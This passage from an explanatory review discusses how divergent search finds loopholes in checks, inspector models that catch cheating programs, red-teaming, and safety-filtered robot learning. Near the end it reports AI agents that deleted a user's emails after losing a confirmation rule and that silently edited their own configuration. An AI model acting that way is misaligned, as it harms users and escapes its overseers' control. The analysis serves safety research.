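The paper gives no error rates for the inspector, so the percentages in the table show how many programs the inspector flagged, not how many cheated. The inspector was the weaker of the two models, so it may have missed some of the stronger model's cheats. Only the stronger model had flagged programs, which suggests that more capable models need more inspection. Both models are now well behind the best available.

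An inspector narrows the gap to candidates that both it and the check accept. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes the inspector makes. If it misses one loophole in ten at random and inspects every offspring afresh, a single line of cheating programs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving five inspections. If it always misses the same kind of loophole, programs that use that kind can reproduce freely. A reward for difference makes consistent mistakes more dangerous, because it keeps pushing the search toward new kinds of candidates until the search finds one that the inspector misjudges. Vesper did not test this, since it maintains diversity only by dividing the population into islands.

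### Looking for loopholes on purpose

If divergent search is good at finding loopholes, a designer can also run it before deployment, inspect what passes, and repair the check. The hockey study did this with a game's goalie. Sheth and colleagues recommend open-ended methods for red-teaming, which means probing a system for weaknesses before someone else does. Wang and colleagues want developers to train "hacker models" that keep generating new exploits, because a detector tuned to a fixed list of known exploits can miss any exploit not on the list.

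A loophole that turns up is useful whatever method found it. An empty result is harder to interpret. Suppose the designer draws 500 passing candidates evenly from 1,000 cells of behaviour space, inspects them all, and finds nothing wrong. With 95% confidence, she can rule out a loophole share above

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

If five of the 1,000 cells contained only loopholes, she would still have had an 8% chance of missing them all. If she recognises only half of the loopholes she inspects, the limit doubles to 1.2%. With 500 draws, she would have sampled about 39% of the cells, and she would need about 3,000 draws to sample 95%.

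The calculation also assumes that the search samples evenly and can reach every cell. Random mutation may not reach a loophole that needs a language model's edits, but a later, more capable search could. Loopholes that share a cell with ordinary candidates may never come up, because one clean example from a cell is weak evidence about the other candidates in it.

Even a very small share can matter if the designer doesn't choose at random. If one cell in 1,000 holds lunging robots and she deploys whichever passing robot travels farthest, she will deploy a lunging robot every time the search finds one. A search that finds no loopholes is most reassuring when it was at least as strong as the search she will use later and favoured the same qualities she will select for.

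### Finding good candidates without testing catastrophic ones

All the remedies so far reject a candidate only after running it, which is too late if a physical robot has already hit somebody. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem of avoiding such tests "selective discovery". They ask how a search can find desirable points without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, what downsides this has, and how confident anyone can be that it will work.

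They propose two benchmarks. The simpler is the one mentioned earlier, in which a novelty search must never run a policy that crashes into a wall. The other uses MAP-Elites with labelled niches and is based on an earlier system that evolved images to match many different categories. The experimenter tells the algorithm which niches are wanted and which are forbidden. The algorithm must find high-scoring solutions for the wanted niches without ever discovering a high-scoring one for a forbidden niche.

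In the second benchmark, the algorithm controls the search mainly by choosing which niches to breed from. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it could base this choice on how the niches are related in meaning. If the forbidden list contained rifles, for example, it might avoid breeding from images that look like other long metal objects. This benchmark leaves more room for error than the one with the wall, because a low-scoring rifle is allowed and could serve as a warning.

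Nobody appears to have published results on either benchmark. The closest work is by Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*. They wanted a six-legged robot to learn many ways of walking without leaving a safe area or needing a person to carry it back to the start. Their method adds several steps to an ordinary search for varied and effective gaits:

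1. A set of neural networks learns from past trials to predict how the robot will move.
2. The program evolves new gaits using these predictions, without running them on the robot.
3. It discards gaits that it expects to take the robot into danger from its current position.
4. It runs the best of the remaining gaits, for example the most novel one, and learns from the result.
5. If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, the program stops trying new gaits and picks a known one to bring it back.

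They compared the method with two others in simulation, using a circular safe area with a radius of 2 metres. Each method had ten runs of up to 10,000 evaluations.

| Method | Average steps outside the safe area | Average resets to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search for varied, effective gaits | 908 | 54 |
| The same with learned predictions but no safety filter | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| Learned predictions and safety filter | 1.0 | 0 |

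The filtered search covered slightly more of the behaviour space than the search that used predictions alone, so the safety filter did not reduce variety. In square rooms with up to 15 columns to avoid, the filtered search did about as well as a version that was reset after every collision.

This is the best evidence that a search can reward novelty and still avoid most dangerous trials. The method assumes that the search can reach candidates in the gap, so it stops the program from running those predicted to be harmful. But it still allowed an average of one step outside the safe area, and it depended on a map of the dangerous areas. Lim and colleagues considered only collisions and leaving the safe area, and left other kinds of danger to future work.

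Like the speed sensor, the filter also has a gap. It checks only the robot's predicted position at the end of each movement, so a gait that crossed the danger area and left it before the end would pass. This hardly matters with short movements and large danger areas, but a divergent search over longer movements might well find such gaits.

A later paper, *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023), applies the method to a real robot with a power cable and a data cable. The robot tries new gaits only inside an exploration zone. In the recovery zone around it, the robot may use only gaits predicted to bring it back. Training stops if the robot leaves the recovery zone too, which is a sensible precaution because the predictions will sometimes be wrong.

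Selective discovery deals with catastrophes that somebody can describe in advance. The algorithm is given the wall, the forbidden niches and the danger area from the start. A loophole is usually something the designer didn't think to describe, so a search could do perfectly on both benchmarks and still fill its archive with loopholes.

As one alternative, Sheth and colleagues suggest letting a search explore only close to behaviours already known to be safe. This doesn't require a list of dangers, but what counts as known to be safe must be chosen carefully. Suppose a robot may stop up to half a metre beyond any robot already accepted as safe. If a robot only has to pass the speed rule to be accepted, the boundary can creep from 10 metres to 10.5, then 11, and eventually 15. If a person has to inspect a robot before it can extend the boundary, that person will see the loophole in the first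 robot that stops past 10 metres.

### The dispute over constraining open-ended systems

The remedies bear on a wider disagreement about whether anyone can usefully constrain a search meant to keep producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) takes the more hopeful view, arguing that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together and that solutions to the safety problems are minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building. It describes open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, so methods that keep exploration safe in reinforcement learning might carry over. The paper also points out that developers need to direct these systems anyway, because a search through all of mathematics could otherwise get lost in obscure theorems.

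Constraints can also make a search more productive. The paper's example is AlphaGo, which discovered strategies that were new to experts partly because the rules of Go kept the search manageable. Likewise, in Soros and colleagues' experiments with coloured creatures, evolution stagnated when the researchers removed the criterion altogether.

Sheth and colleagues stress that a once-effective constraint may stop working as an open-ended system gains skills and changes its surroundings. They argue that developers must deal with these risks before deployment. They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

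The two positions are closer than they sound. The hopeful paper says it is still an open problem to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend constraints, including limits on how much more complex each new output may be and general principles that would apply in any situation. They also say they do not want blanket restrictions on open-ended research.

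They do seem to differ on how long a constraint lasts, which probably depends on what the constraint measures. A rule that a robot must end its run inside the maze means the same thing in the thousandth generation as in the first. The rule about speed readings works for steady walkers but stops working once robots can time their lunges. A limit on the robot's true speed at every moment would not have this problem, but it too could become wrong if the robot moved to a building where even 1 metre per second was dangerous.

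Whether people can keep up is also in dispute. Under the definition both papers use, an open-ended system's outputs must be novel and must also become more predictable to an observer who keeps learning. A system that people can no longer learn to understand is therefore no longer open-ended for them. According to the hopeful paper, human players improved their results against AlphaGo by studying its play. This is evidence that observers can learn from such a system, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Sheth and colleagues expect some systems to produce new things faster than institutions can absorb them. The shared definition can't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify how fast the observer has to learn.

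The claim about a necessary trade-off is the easiest to test, and the walking robot experiment is evidence against its strongest form. With the safety filter, the robot spent far less time in danger and covered slightly more of the behaviour space in the same number of trials. The method used extra computation for predictions, so it may have been slower by another measure. It also had a map of the dangers, which an open-ended system in the wider world would not have.

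Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. In one, an agent dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation because its working memory was full, then started to delete a user's emails. This was a serious failure of control, but the instruction the agent lost was still valid. In another reported case, an agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. That fits their argument better because the agent was changing its own guidance. Neither case shows how quickly a constraint that stays in place loses its value.

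Ecoffet and colleagues found the evidence from nature similarly mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can steer the products of evolution after the fact. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. The breeders succeeded by choosing which animals could breed in each generation, whereas the bees and toads were released and left to spread. If the comparison holds for computer searches, continued selection should work better than a constraint set once at the start.

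Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then splitting it into several copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If the copies ended up with similar products, designers would have a better chance of writing constraints in advance. A more direct test would keep one check fixed during a long run and have people inspect samples of what it accepted early and late. If the share of loopholes rose from 2% to 4%, they would need to inspect about 1,100 candidates from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Repeating the test with a check that someone updated during the run would show whether the updates kept the share of loopholes from rising.
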